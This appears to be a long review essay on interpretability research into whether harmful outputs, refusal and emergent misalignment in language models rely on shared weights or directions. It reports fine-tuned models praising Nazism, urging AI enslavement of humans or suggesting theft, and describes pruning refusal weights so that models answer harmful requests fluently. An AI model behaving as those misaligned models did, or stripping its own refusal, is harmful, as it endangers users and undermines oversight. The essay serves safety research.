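The sequence cannot establish that cause. Each version had additional training of a different kind and on different data, and Orgad and colleagues say that separating these influences would take a controlled experiment. A large improvement, from 46.4% to 70.4%, came with the extension to longer documents, before alignment training had officially begun. Cautious language after pruning also first increased at this stage, so the new documents may have contained examples of refusal, but the extra training could also have helped in some other way.

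### Producing, refusing, explaining and detecting

A model can produce harmful text, refuse to, explain why a request is harmful, or just label it harmful. Orgad and colleagues removed the weights for each of these abilities in turn and measured the other three. Removing the harmful-output weights had the following effects.

| Measure | Llama 8B, before → after | Qwen 14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
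| Harmful output (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |

Except for the refusal figures, these results come from replies whose openings the researchers wrote, because the pruned models otherwise refused even to explain why something was harmful. The ability to produce harmful content is clearly separable from the other abilities. But the pruned Llama also misjudged nearly a third of harmless requests, so its ability to recognise harm was not intact.

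Removing the refusal weights had the opposite main effect. Llama's refusals fell to 6% and Qwen's to 4%, and both models wrote harmful answers fluently. Both also became worse at judging harm. Qwen recognised only 63% of harmful requests, and Llama raised more false alarms. After a more aggressive method of removing refusal, Qwen's explanations of why requests were harmful were fluent but missed the point. For example, it said that a request for help with software piracy was harmful because "pirate software" is an ambiguous phrase. Some of what the models use to refuse therefore also seems to help them reason about harm.

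However, refusal may not depend on explicitly recognising harm. When the researchers removed the detection weights from Qwen, it stopped labelling any request as harmful but still refused 81% of the harmful ones. This is only suggestive, because Qwen's scores on other short reasoning tests also fell, and the pruning may simply have stopped it from answering "yes" when asked whether a request was harmful. In Llama, the researchers found no way to remove detection without also destroying factual accuracy and coherent writing. Llama's detection of harm is therefore not known to have a single point of failure as defined here, which requires the rest of the model to keep working.

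*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025), which distinguished the harm signal from the refusal signal, also reports that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal judgement of harmfulness. These results are evidence against a single mechanism controlling everything a model does about harm. A model can lose the ability to refuse while keeping the ability to produce harmful output, or the reverse, and it mostly still recognises harm after losing the ability to produce it.

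### A different set of weights for broad misconduct

Emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow narrow fine-tuning, is another way to test whether the same mechanism underlies all harmful behaviour. If the weights used to answer harmful requests also produce misconduct in general, removing them should prevent emergent misalignment.

Orgad and colleagues used three sets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and personal finance. For each set, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples, had it answer 1,000 further questions, and found the weights that contributed most to its bad answers. They then removed these weights from the original model and fine-tuned the pruned model. They counted a reply to an open-ended question as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning.

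The pruned models learned to give bad advice on the narrow subject as well as intact ones, but the misconduct spread much less beyond it. For example, when a user said she had had enough of her husband, a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice suggested stealing from him, while the pruned version suggested couples therapy. In most cases, removing weights identified using one subject also reduced the misconduct caused by fine-tuning on another. Random pruning had no such effect. Removing the chosen weights sometimes reduced the models' abilities, including a significant drop in Qwen 14B's coding.

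Removing the weights for harmful requests, by contrast, reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally and weakly. In Llama, the researchers used the same p and q for harmful requests as for bad advice on sports and finance, so the number of candidate weights doesn't explain the difference. Orgad and colleagues conclude that complying with harmful requests and emergent misalignment seem to be distinct phenomena. Each has a mechanism that several subjects share, but the two mechanisms appear largely separate.

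Earlier descriptions of the study made a stronger claim. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*, the abstract for ICLR 2026, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, the abstract for ICML 2026, both say that the compression of harmful capabilities "explains emergent misalignment". The reasoning is that if harmful capabilities share a few weights, fine-tuning that engages those weights in one field will affect the others. As support, both abstracts cite the removal of "harm generation weights in a narrow domain", which readers could easily mistake for the weights behind harmful requests.

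The current paper's abstract claims only that a sparse set of weights contributes to emergent misalignment and that different subjects share many of those weights. Its title no longer includes the word "unified". Orgad was using the new wording by 19 June 2026, in the invited talk *LLMs Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism, Shared Across Harm Types*, and the current text cites a web page accessed on 1 July. The more cautious version is therefore the later one, and it fits the evidence better. If compression explained emergent misalignment, models with less compression should show less of it, but the experiments do not test this.

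### Why another search found no safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for something similar and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. For example, two different directions give a plane. Several proposed defences assume that safety has its own subspace, which developers could protect during later fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters.

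Researchers subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its aligned version and broke the difference into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the change each accounted for. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along the leading directions. An update along these directions improved performance on mathematics more than an equally large update along random directions, and it also made a harmful model more harmful, so the directions' influence was not specific to safety.

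In a more realistic test, a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. Fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics score from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale of 1 to 5. A defence would need to undo the rise in harmfulness and keep the gain in mathematics. When the researchers deleted the part of the update along the leading alignment directions, both fell. Deleting random directions reduced harmfulness about as much and lowered the mathematics score less.

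Ponkshe and colleagues also compared whole weight updates. Updates from harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with those from mathematical fine-tuning than with those from alignment training, even though harmful fine-tuning and alignment training both affect safety. The activations for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with the activations for mathematics problems. The researchers conclude that safety is deeply entangled with general learning.

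This is good evidence against defences that protect the largest directions of change. It is much weaker evidence that no small separable part exists, because the dimensions the subspaces share dominate the overlap measure. If two subspaces have 100 dimensions each and share 99 of them, their overlap is 0.99, even if the remaining dimension controls whether the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues found their direction by its effect on behaviour, and Orgad and colleagues chose weights for their effect on harmful answers. Neither that direction nor those weights would necessarily be among the largest changes.

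Model size may also explain some of the disagreement. In Qwen models, Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful output from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, and at 7 billion they could do so only with significant side effects. The separation was clearest at 14 and 32 billion, which is larger than any model Ponkshe and colleagues studied. However, Ponkshe and colleagues repeated their weight experiments on a model whose safety training consisted only of preference optimisation, and found the same entanglement. Preference optimisation therefore does not always produce a separation that is visible in the largest directions.

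### A weakness that defenders could use

Losing the few weights behind refusal makes a model more dangerous, whereas losing the few behind harmful output makes it safer. A developer could therefore remove the weights behind harmful output before releasing a model, though this would make the model somewhat overcautious.

Pruning might help with the accidental damage that Guo and colleagues observed after harmless fine-tuning. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on ordinary instructions, the intact version's harmfulness score reached 0.30 and the pruned version's reached 0.04. The benefit was smaller in Qwen 32B, where the intact version scored 0.22 and the pruned version 0.15.

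Deliberate retraining recovered more of the pruned models' harmful output. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples partly restored it, so pruning had disrupted the ability to write such answers without erasing the underlying knowledge. The usual classifier mostly missed how incomplete the recovery was. A second model rated the answers from 1 to 10 for how useful they would be to a malicious person. The median for intact models after the same fine-tuning was 9, while many more of the pruned models' answers scored between 1 and 4. These low-scoring answers often had the headings and numbered steps of a harmful answer but no usable content. One answer to a request for a poem praising a genocide condemned the genocide instead.

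Pruning therefore gives a model a partial second barrier besides refusal, by damaging its ability to write harmful answers. In an ordinary chat model, that ability is intact when refusal is disabled. In the hardest test on new requests, the damage from pruning roughly halved Llama's harmfulness score.

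## Is there one switch between good and bad conduct?

A chatbot can misbehave without being asked for anything harmful. It may recommend a crime to a bored user or hide security holes in code it writes for a customer. Refusal gives no protection here because there is no harmful request to refuse, so premise 3 needs separate evidence for conduct in general. Most of that evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad effects on a model's conduct. A single switch between good and bad conduct would easily explain these effects, because the training would flip the switch and change everything that depends on it.

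### After training on insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of test cases. It also sometimes answered ordinary questions by praising Nazi ideology, giving illegal advice or claiming that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models showed almost no effect.

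These rates depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the 20% rate fell to 6% on a broader set of 48 questions. The rates also depend on a second language model, which grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. To avoid counting gibberish as misaligned, most of these studies count only answers that score below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence.

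In Betley and colleagues' control experiments, training on secure code did not have the effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind the answers rather than the code itself.

In a third control, models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they did not show the same broad misconduct. The insecure-code models typically kept refusing explicit harmful requests while misbehaving elsewhere. Refusal and general conduct can therefore fail separately, which fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that pruning the weights behind harmful answers did little to prevent emergent misalignment.

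The misconduct also varied with the format and wording of the prompt. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned other models on number sequences written by a model told to be evil, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911. Those models misbehaved most when a question had the same layout as the training data. The insecure-code models misbehaved more often when asked to answer in the form of Python code, and fine-tuning can even produce a model that misbehaves only when a particular word appears. So if there is a general switch, other parts of the network control when it turns on.

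### One direction in several models

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training small additions to them, called adapters. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, can change the activations along only one direction.

In a 2025 forum post, Edward Turner and Anna Soligo reported using adapters to train Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice until 18.8% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They then subtracted the model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. When they added the resulting direction to the original chat model, up to 50% of its answers became misaligned.

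For the opposite test, they computed a direction from a version of the model with only nine rank-1 adapters. Removing it cut that version's misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1%. Removing the same direction from a version with 336 larger adapters, trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, cut the rate from 20.2% to 4.5%. The second result is more informative because a direction that represented only bad medical advice should have had little effect on a model trained to recommend dangerous sports.

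Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether the same components produce the misconduct in different models. They trained three versions of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked 368 attention heads in each version by how far they moved the activations towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five of all three versions, whereas random rankings would share about 0.001 heads on average. Some overlap was likely anyway, because the versions share their original weights and the researchers computed all three misalignment directions from the same set of answers, written by the medical version.

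Replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model had the following effects.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The chosen heads matter, but between a quarter and three-fifths of the misconduct remained without them. The test used only nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir also copied the outputs of the three common heads from one version to another. This reproduced between 59% and 119% of the heads' usual effect on which of two fixed answers the model was more likely to give, so the heads seem to do similar work in each version.

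Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI searched more widely in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They compared the features' activations before and after fine-tuning the model on bad answers in nine fields. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, and kept the ten that controlled misconduct best. In ordinary text, the strongest of these responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misconduct. The rise in its activation also distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

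The feature's activation rose even when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad and the models' misalignment scores were still zero. Part of the network can therefore shift towards misconduct before behaviour changes, as we would expect if several signals add up and affect behaviour only when their total passes a threshold.

### How easily does good behaviour return?

Wang and colleagues found that a misaligned GPT-4o was easy to realign, as it would be if a single, easily flipped switch controlled its conduct. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Since some of this narrow habit remained after the broad misconduct had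 largely gone, the two do not depend on exactly the same thing.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) urge caution about such recoveries in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misconduct, and the second round of risky training did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round could misalign the model again.

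Rao and colleagues conclude that the difference in length explained most of the apparent rapid recovery. Their evidence is clearer on how long the recovery lasts than on how fast it happens. They reproduced emergent misalignment but did not find a consistent change inside the adapters at the moment misconduct appeared, although an earlier study had reported one. Their experiments cover one model and mainly one subject. Wang and colleagues' recovery worked with both code and health advice, whose answers probably differ in length, so length alone may not explain it.

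### A cause is not necessarily a gate

If all misconduct must pass through one gate, holding that gate at its "good" value will stop misconduct however it arose. But a direction that causes misconduct when added to a model's internal signals might be only one of several routes. Steering and removal experiments are easy to misread on this point, because a small change in those signals can greatly change how often the model misbehaves even if other routes exist.

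In an invented example of the problem, internal signals add to the log-odds of a misaligned answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of such an answer. The original model has log-odds of −5. Bad fine-tuning adds 3 through direction A and 1 through direction B, and the two work independently.

| State of the model | Log-odds | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −5 | 0.7% |
| Fine-tuned, A and B both active | −1 | 27% |
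| Fine-tuned, A removed | −4 | 1.8% |
| Fine-tuned, B removed | −2 | 12% |
| Original, with 5 added along A alone or B alone | 0 | 50% |

Removing A eliminates 93% of the misconduct, and adding A to the original model causes plenty of it. These results don't show that A was a gate, because B still works and could cause just as much misconduct if it grew stronger. To show that A was a gate, one would have to hold A fixed and find that nothing else could make the model misbehave.

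Nadaf came closer to that test by removing the suspected part while misconduct was still developing. He had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the speaker was described as careful. Since the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from these differences before doing any harmful fine-tuning.

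Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the directions throughout fine-tuning, the figure was 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model increased misconduct with each higher dose, up to 45.4%.

This is weaker evidence for a gate than it looks, because the model without those directions also failed to learn the narrow bad advice. Its score for giving such advice was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.902 after ordinary fine-tuning. If it learned no misconduct, there was none to spread. Nadaf points out that this score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it cannot distinguish a general improvement in the answers from a failure to learn.

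Removing the directions after fine-tuning had a much smaller effect, eliminating 36% of the misconduct (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). The directions therefore seem necessary for the misconduct to form, but they are responsible for only about a third of it afterwards. The rest may arise in other ways, or this kind of removal may be weaker. Ed and Anna removed far more, but they took their direction from a model that was already misaligned, so it could include whatever the fine-tuning had added.

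Three attempts to edit the misconduct out of the weights afterwards also failed. In one, Nadaf removed the directions from the weights that write to the activations, but he had to steer the edited model just as strongly as the unedited one before it misbehaved. He edited only one set of weight directions, so another edit might work better.

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked instead at features that had weakened during bad fine-tuning. Many of them respond to explanations, advice or the answers in question-and-answer texts. The one that had weakened most is especially active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models, without making them incoherent.

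Yet many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little misconduct when the researchers steered the original model away from them. The toxic persona feature, by contrast, could both cause misconduct and restore good behaviour. OpenAI concludes that some features drive misconduct while others protect against it. This matters more than ease of repair in judging whether there is a single point of failure. If weakening a protective feature does not make the model misbehave, good conduct does not depend on that feature alone. The evidence is only suggestive, because steering against a feature does not delete it and the researchers used one fixed strength.

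### Where the common direction breaks down

Ed and Anna caused broad misconduct with a single rank-1 adapter, but the direction it wrote had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer. The effects of the two directions were more similar later in the network, with a cosine of 0.42. The two directions may therefore feed into a partly shared later process, much like the perpendicular refusal directions that influence each other in later layers. If there is a single switch, it could be in that process, but a cosine of 0.42 leaves room for substantial differences between the two effects.

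Some of what the model learned was also specific to medicine. In the version with nine adapters, two seemed to specialise in bad medical advice and six in general misconduct. Wang and colleagues found that their ten features produced different kinds of misconduct. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of faults, and none matched the effect of any single feature.

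Directions computed from six fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B diverge further. The directions from two versions that different teams trained on bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.85, and those from the versions trained on financial and sports advice had a cosine of 0.75. But the average medical direction was at about 100° to the average direction from two versions trained on swearing and on malicious answers. Only 5.6% of the medical direction's variance lay in the space spanned by the swearing and malicious-answer directions.

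This comparison is informal, and 5.6% is still about a hundred times what we would expect by chance in 4,096 dimensions. Swearing is also a doubtful example of misconduct, since the answers in that training set were otherwise helpful. But if every kind of bad behaviour moved the model along one line, the angle should be well below 90°.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea of a universal direction. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, which agrees with the earlier findings. But the average cosine between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. The researchers then tried to repair the model trained on bad medical advice by removing a direction.

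| Direction removed from the medical version | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| Its own | 1.30% |
| The one from the insecure-code version | 15.28% |

Removing the wrong direction more than tripled the misconduct. This is hard to explain if there is a single switch whose direction can be extracted from any misaligned model, but there could still be one that this averaging method fails to isolate. The transfer from medicine to sports may have worked partly because both data sets consist of people asking for advice.

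Li and colleagues tested whether this format matters by rewriting advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Changing the format reduced misconduct by 52.5% on average, and misconduct spread further with the advice format than with the code format. Most of the test questions are conversational, so this may be another case of misconduct spreading most readily to questions that resemble the training data.

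They also measured that resemblance before any narrow harmful training, by recording how far each test question's activations lay from the average for the training prompts. The further away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers to it tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer. When they instead instructed the original models to be evil, the correlation averaged −0.08 over the four models they compared, so the instruction affected distant questions about as much as near ones.

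Li and colleagues take this as evidence that emergent misalignment is not a complete change to an evil persona. The evidence does not rule out a weaker version of that idea, in which a persona feature becomes more active the more a question resembles the training data.

Restoring safe behavior can also be easier than damaging it. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice, copying the outputs of 17 attention heads from the original model raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36. Removing one direction raised the number only to 10. Adding that direction to the original model cut its safe answers from 14 to 9 out of 15, but a random direction of the same size cut them to 12. The test had too few questions to show whether the direction itself caused any misconduct. The direction came from comparing two models on medical prompts, which may explain why it had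 a weaker effect than Ed and Anna's direction, which was computed from misaligned and aligned answers.

For general conduct, the evidence supports a weak version of premise 3. Some internal signals influence misconduct across many subjects, and one of them can be enough to cause it. Nobody has yet found a single mechanism that all misconduct depends on, and the insecure-code result is evidence against the simplest candidate.

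### Why does a narrow lesson spread?

Wang and colleagues propose that models learn many kinds of character in pretraining, including bad ones, because their training texts are full of people with consistent traits. On this account, fine-tuning that rewards bad car-repair advice strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because that makes the rewarded answers more probable, and the same character also recommends crimes. Reinforcement learning experiments gave this explanation some support. Models rewarded for incorrect answers, without examples to imitate, also became broadly misaligned, and a "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in their written reasoning.

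Nadaf's experiment adds evidence that something like this exists before the harmful fine-tuning. He extracted persona directions separately for four unrelated subjects, including code, and their average overlap was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. But his model had already been through alignment training, so the result does not show that pretraining created the overlap.

His test of whether intent matters gave mixed results. With identical code, the first training step pushed the model about 7% harder towards misaligned answers when the code looked like a careless reply than when it looked like teaching material. But a first step on harmless chat pushed it even harder. After full training, the versions trained on teaching material gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, and the others 1.8% to 5.2%. This model's behaviour therefore did not show the contrast that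 Betley and colleagues found between careless and educational code.

The persona explanation requires a shared representation, but compression is only one possible reason a model would have one. A single variable for the kind of person speaking allows a shorter description of the training texts, because it helps predict text on every subject. A model could also learn such a variable simply because bad traits often occur together in those texts.

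The finding that a general solution is more stable and efficient than a narrow one involves simplicity more directly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could favour the narrow solution when Qwen2.5-32B was trained on risky financial advice. None of the schedules produced a model that had learned the advice equally well and behaved substantially better elsewhere. This result is consistent with the earlier finding, but they tried only a few kinds of schedule on one data set.

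Mechanistic compression, which alignment training is supposed to produce, is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had been pretrained but not alignment-trained, and it became misaligned more often than the chat version. Because the model answered everything with code, they had to put each question inside a programming task, which makes the exact rates unreliable. The effect therefore does not require compression by alignment training, unless the pretrained model had already seen alignment data, as Orgad and colleagues suspect of Qwen models.

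A geometric explanation uses compression in yet another sense. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, argue that strengthening one feature therefore strengthens its neighbours. If fine-tuning moves the activations by an amount α along the direction for insecure code, d_code, the change in a toxic feature with direction d_toxic is

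change = α × ⟨d_toxic, d_code⟩

When both directions have length 1, the bracket is the cosine of the angle between them. In Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine with toxic features was 0.209 for insecure-code features and 0.047 for secure-code features. A push of 10 along an insecure-code feature would therefore raise a toxic feature by about 2.1 on average, compared with about 0.5 for the same push along a secure-code feature.

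The pattern held in all five models tested, but the cosine did not reliably predict how much each model misbehaved. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest cosine, 0.303, but gave 35 misaligned answers after insecure-code training, compared with 97 from Gemma 2 2B. Minegishi and colleagues also removed the half of a mixed training set that lay closest to toxic features. This reduced misaligned answers from 87 to 57, while removing examples at random left 84. Using a language model to pick out the harmful examples worked almost as well, leaving 59. The researchers describe their evidence as mainly correlational because they did not test the effect of moving two features closer together or further apart.

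Superposition packs many features into limited space without merging them into one concept. In this account, insecure code and toxicity are separate features that interfere with each other, so the spread of misconduct from one to the other would not show that a single switch controls both. The spread may not even require limited space. Minegishi and colleagues expect features that occur together in text to have similar directions, and a network with plenty of room might arrange them that way too.

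Similarity between questions could also explain part of the spread without any compression. A model that learns to answer one prompt badly will tend to change its answers to prompts it represents similarly. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and test prompts in similar directions. They could use the activations on test questions before fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful the later answers would be. Much of the remaining variation must come from something else, such as the content of the training answers.

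Pretraining data also affects how far misalignment spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used small models and artificial tasks, each with an ordinary and a "misaligned" version. When pretraining included more of the misaligned version, later misaligned training on the hardest task spread further to other domains. The spread rose from about 0.20 to 0.37, relative to the training's effect on the task itself. The earlier exposure seems to have given the models representations through which the effects of later training could spread, despite alignment training in between.

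## Is a shared sense of good and bad a danger or a safeguard?

Researchers disagree about whether it is good for the same internal signals to influence a network's behaviour across many subjects. One change to a shared signal can corrupt many behaviours, but developers might also be able to use the signal to correct many behaviours at once, or check them all in one place.

### The alignment paradox

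In the opinion column *The AI Alignment Paradox*, Robert West and Roland Aydin argue that the better developers align a model, the easier it may become to misalign. They reason that knowing what is good requires knowing what is bad, and developers often define good behaviour as the absence of bad behaviour, as in "harmlessness". Alignment training then sharpens the distinction until the model represents it separately from other properties of a text, such as its subject or style. Someone could then switch the model's behaviour from good to bad while leaving its other abilities intact, which West and Aydin call "sign-inversion".

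The column reports no experiments of its own. Its starting claim is plausible, since a model can't decline harmful requests without some way of recognising them. But a model could recognise different kinds of harm in unrelated ways, so the claim doesn't show that there is one line to reverse.

The step from clean separation to easy steering has better support. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested it on six chat models, using 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. For each set, they computed the mean-difference direction μ between the two kinds of answer, and measured separation as

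separation = ‖μ‖² / (variance of one group + variance of the other)

If the two averages are 4 apart and each group has a total variance of 2, the separation is 4²/(2 + 2) = 4. Halving the distance reduces the separation to 1. Separation had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which is how much the model's preference for the target answer rises as one adds more of the direction. In a simulation with a known true direction, separation closely tracked how well the estimated direction matched the true one. Clean separation may therefore help mainly by making the right direction easier to find. However, the study compared different concepts, not more and less aligned versions of one model.

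There is less evidence that alignment training increases the separation. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) describes a related paradox, that larger models separate concepts more cleanly and so become easier to steer. It compared model sizes using messages with positive and negative emotions, because the smaller models had no aligned versions. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) compared an aligned model with a pretrained one and found bad behaviour about five times as distinguishable in the aligned model. However, it tested only two behaviours and left the implication as an "open conjecture".

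An experiment at OpenAI came closer to testing the paradox's conclusion, and the result went against it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, trained a model with reinforcement learning, using 5% of the data to reward traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They trained a comparison model on ordinary data with the same amount of computation. They then told both models to act as a careful or a bad medical adviser, and averaged their scores on five health and mental-health tests.

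| Instruction | Ordinary training | With beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Careful adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |
| Bad adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |

Telling the models to be careful improved both by about the same amount, but telling them to be bad hurt the better-aligned model less than half as much as the other. If alignment training only sharpened a single reversible distinction between good and bad, the better-aligned model should have been at least as easy to push toward bad behavior. However, this test used written instructions, so the paradox could still hold for someone who can edit activations directly.

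### The Waluigi argument

A similar worry spread through AI safety forums in 2023 under the name "the Waluigi effect", after the mischievous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. The worry is that training a language model to play a character with some trait makes the opposite character easier to produce.

One argument that a shared sense of good and bad is a danger is based on description length. Suppose a good assistant has ten traits, each of which takes 200 bits to describe, plus one bit to say whether the character has the trait or its opposite. The full description takes 2,010 bits. Once the model has that description, it needs at most ten more bits to describe the complete opposite, one for each trait. Another argument is based on the training texts, where heroes tend to appear alongside villains, and a forum rule against a topic suggests that people there keep raising it.

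The bit-counting works only for characters that alignment training had to specify. A model already learns the concepts "kind" and "unkind" in pretraining, so teaching it to be kind barely reduces the number of bits needed to specify unkindness. Most traits also have no single opposite. The opposite of a careful doctor might be a reckless one, a quack, or one too cautious to treat anyone. Even if each of the ten traits had one opposite, there would be 1,023 ways to reverse at least one of them.

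Some people saw emergent misalignment as confirmation of the Waluigi effect. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the models were reversing their earlier training, because GPT-4o's habits that were neither good nor bad did not seem to reverse, and it also misbehaved in ways that its training had probably never addressed. On this view, the models had learned to do whatever people generally disapprove of. Their misbehavior may be less uniform than that, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that insecure-code models tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice give harmful recommendations.

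Training on a trait and training against its opposite also have different effects. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that teaching a model to disagree with descriptions of bad traits worked better than teaching it to agree with descriptions of good ones. At the same level of safety, the model kept about 19% more of its score on a short knowledge test than under any other variant. If the model represented good and bad as exact opposites, the two kinds of training should have had roughly the same effect.

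A stronger version of the Waluigi argument holds that long conversations tend to slide into the bad character. A sincerely polite character is always polite and an impostor only sometimes, so one rude reply exposes the impostor, but no number of polite replies can rule it out. Critics answered with a calculation that assumes the two characters are equally likely at first and the impostor is polite half the time. Each polite reply then doubles the odds that the character is sincere. After five of them, the chance of an impostor is 1 in 33, and the chance that the next reply is rude is 1.5%. Measured from the start of the conversation, the chance that a rude reply ever comes is 50%, the same as the initial chance of an impostor.

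If the model could instead use only the last five replies, the risk would stay at 1.5% per reply, and a rude reply would have a 78% chance of appearing within the next hundred. Modern models can take in far more text, so the slide into rudeness should be much slower, if it happens at all.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) model the effect mathematically in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat a network as a weighted combination of simpler agents, each of which assigns its own probabilities to the possible outputs. Within this framework, they prove that eliciting a benevolent character induces an antagonistic one, and that eliciting the antagonistic character and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than reinforcing the benevolent one alone. The advantage of training against bad traits is consistent with the second result, but that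 experiment was not designed to test the theorem, and it is unclear whether real models divide into agents this way.

### One thing to guard

The forum post *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* argues that a shared representation of misconduct would be very good news. If insecure code, hostility to humans and the pursuit of power each had a separate representation, developers would need a separate fix for each and could never be sure they had found every one. If the representation were shared, a single intervention could also suppress kinds of misconduct that nobody had thought to look for. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* likewise suggests monitoring the direction it identifies for general misalignment.

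The post's own evidence is mixed. It describes tuning four directions in a 14-billion-parameter coding model, each on a single example of harmful code. All four made harmful answers to unrelated questions more common, so finding a direction that affects general conduct takes little data. But the four directions differed from one another, with cosines between them of 0.22 to 0.37, and their cosines with a direction tuned on a hostile remark in plain English were only about 0.1. Used alone, the four often made the model refuse, which suggests that refusal was acting as a separate check on the push towards harm.

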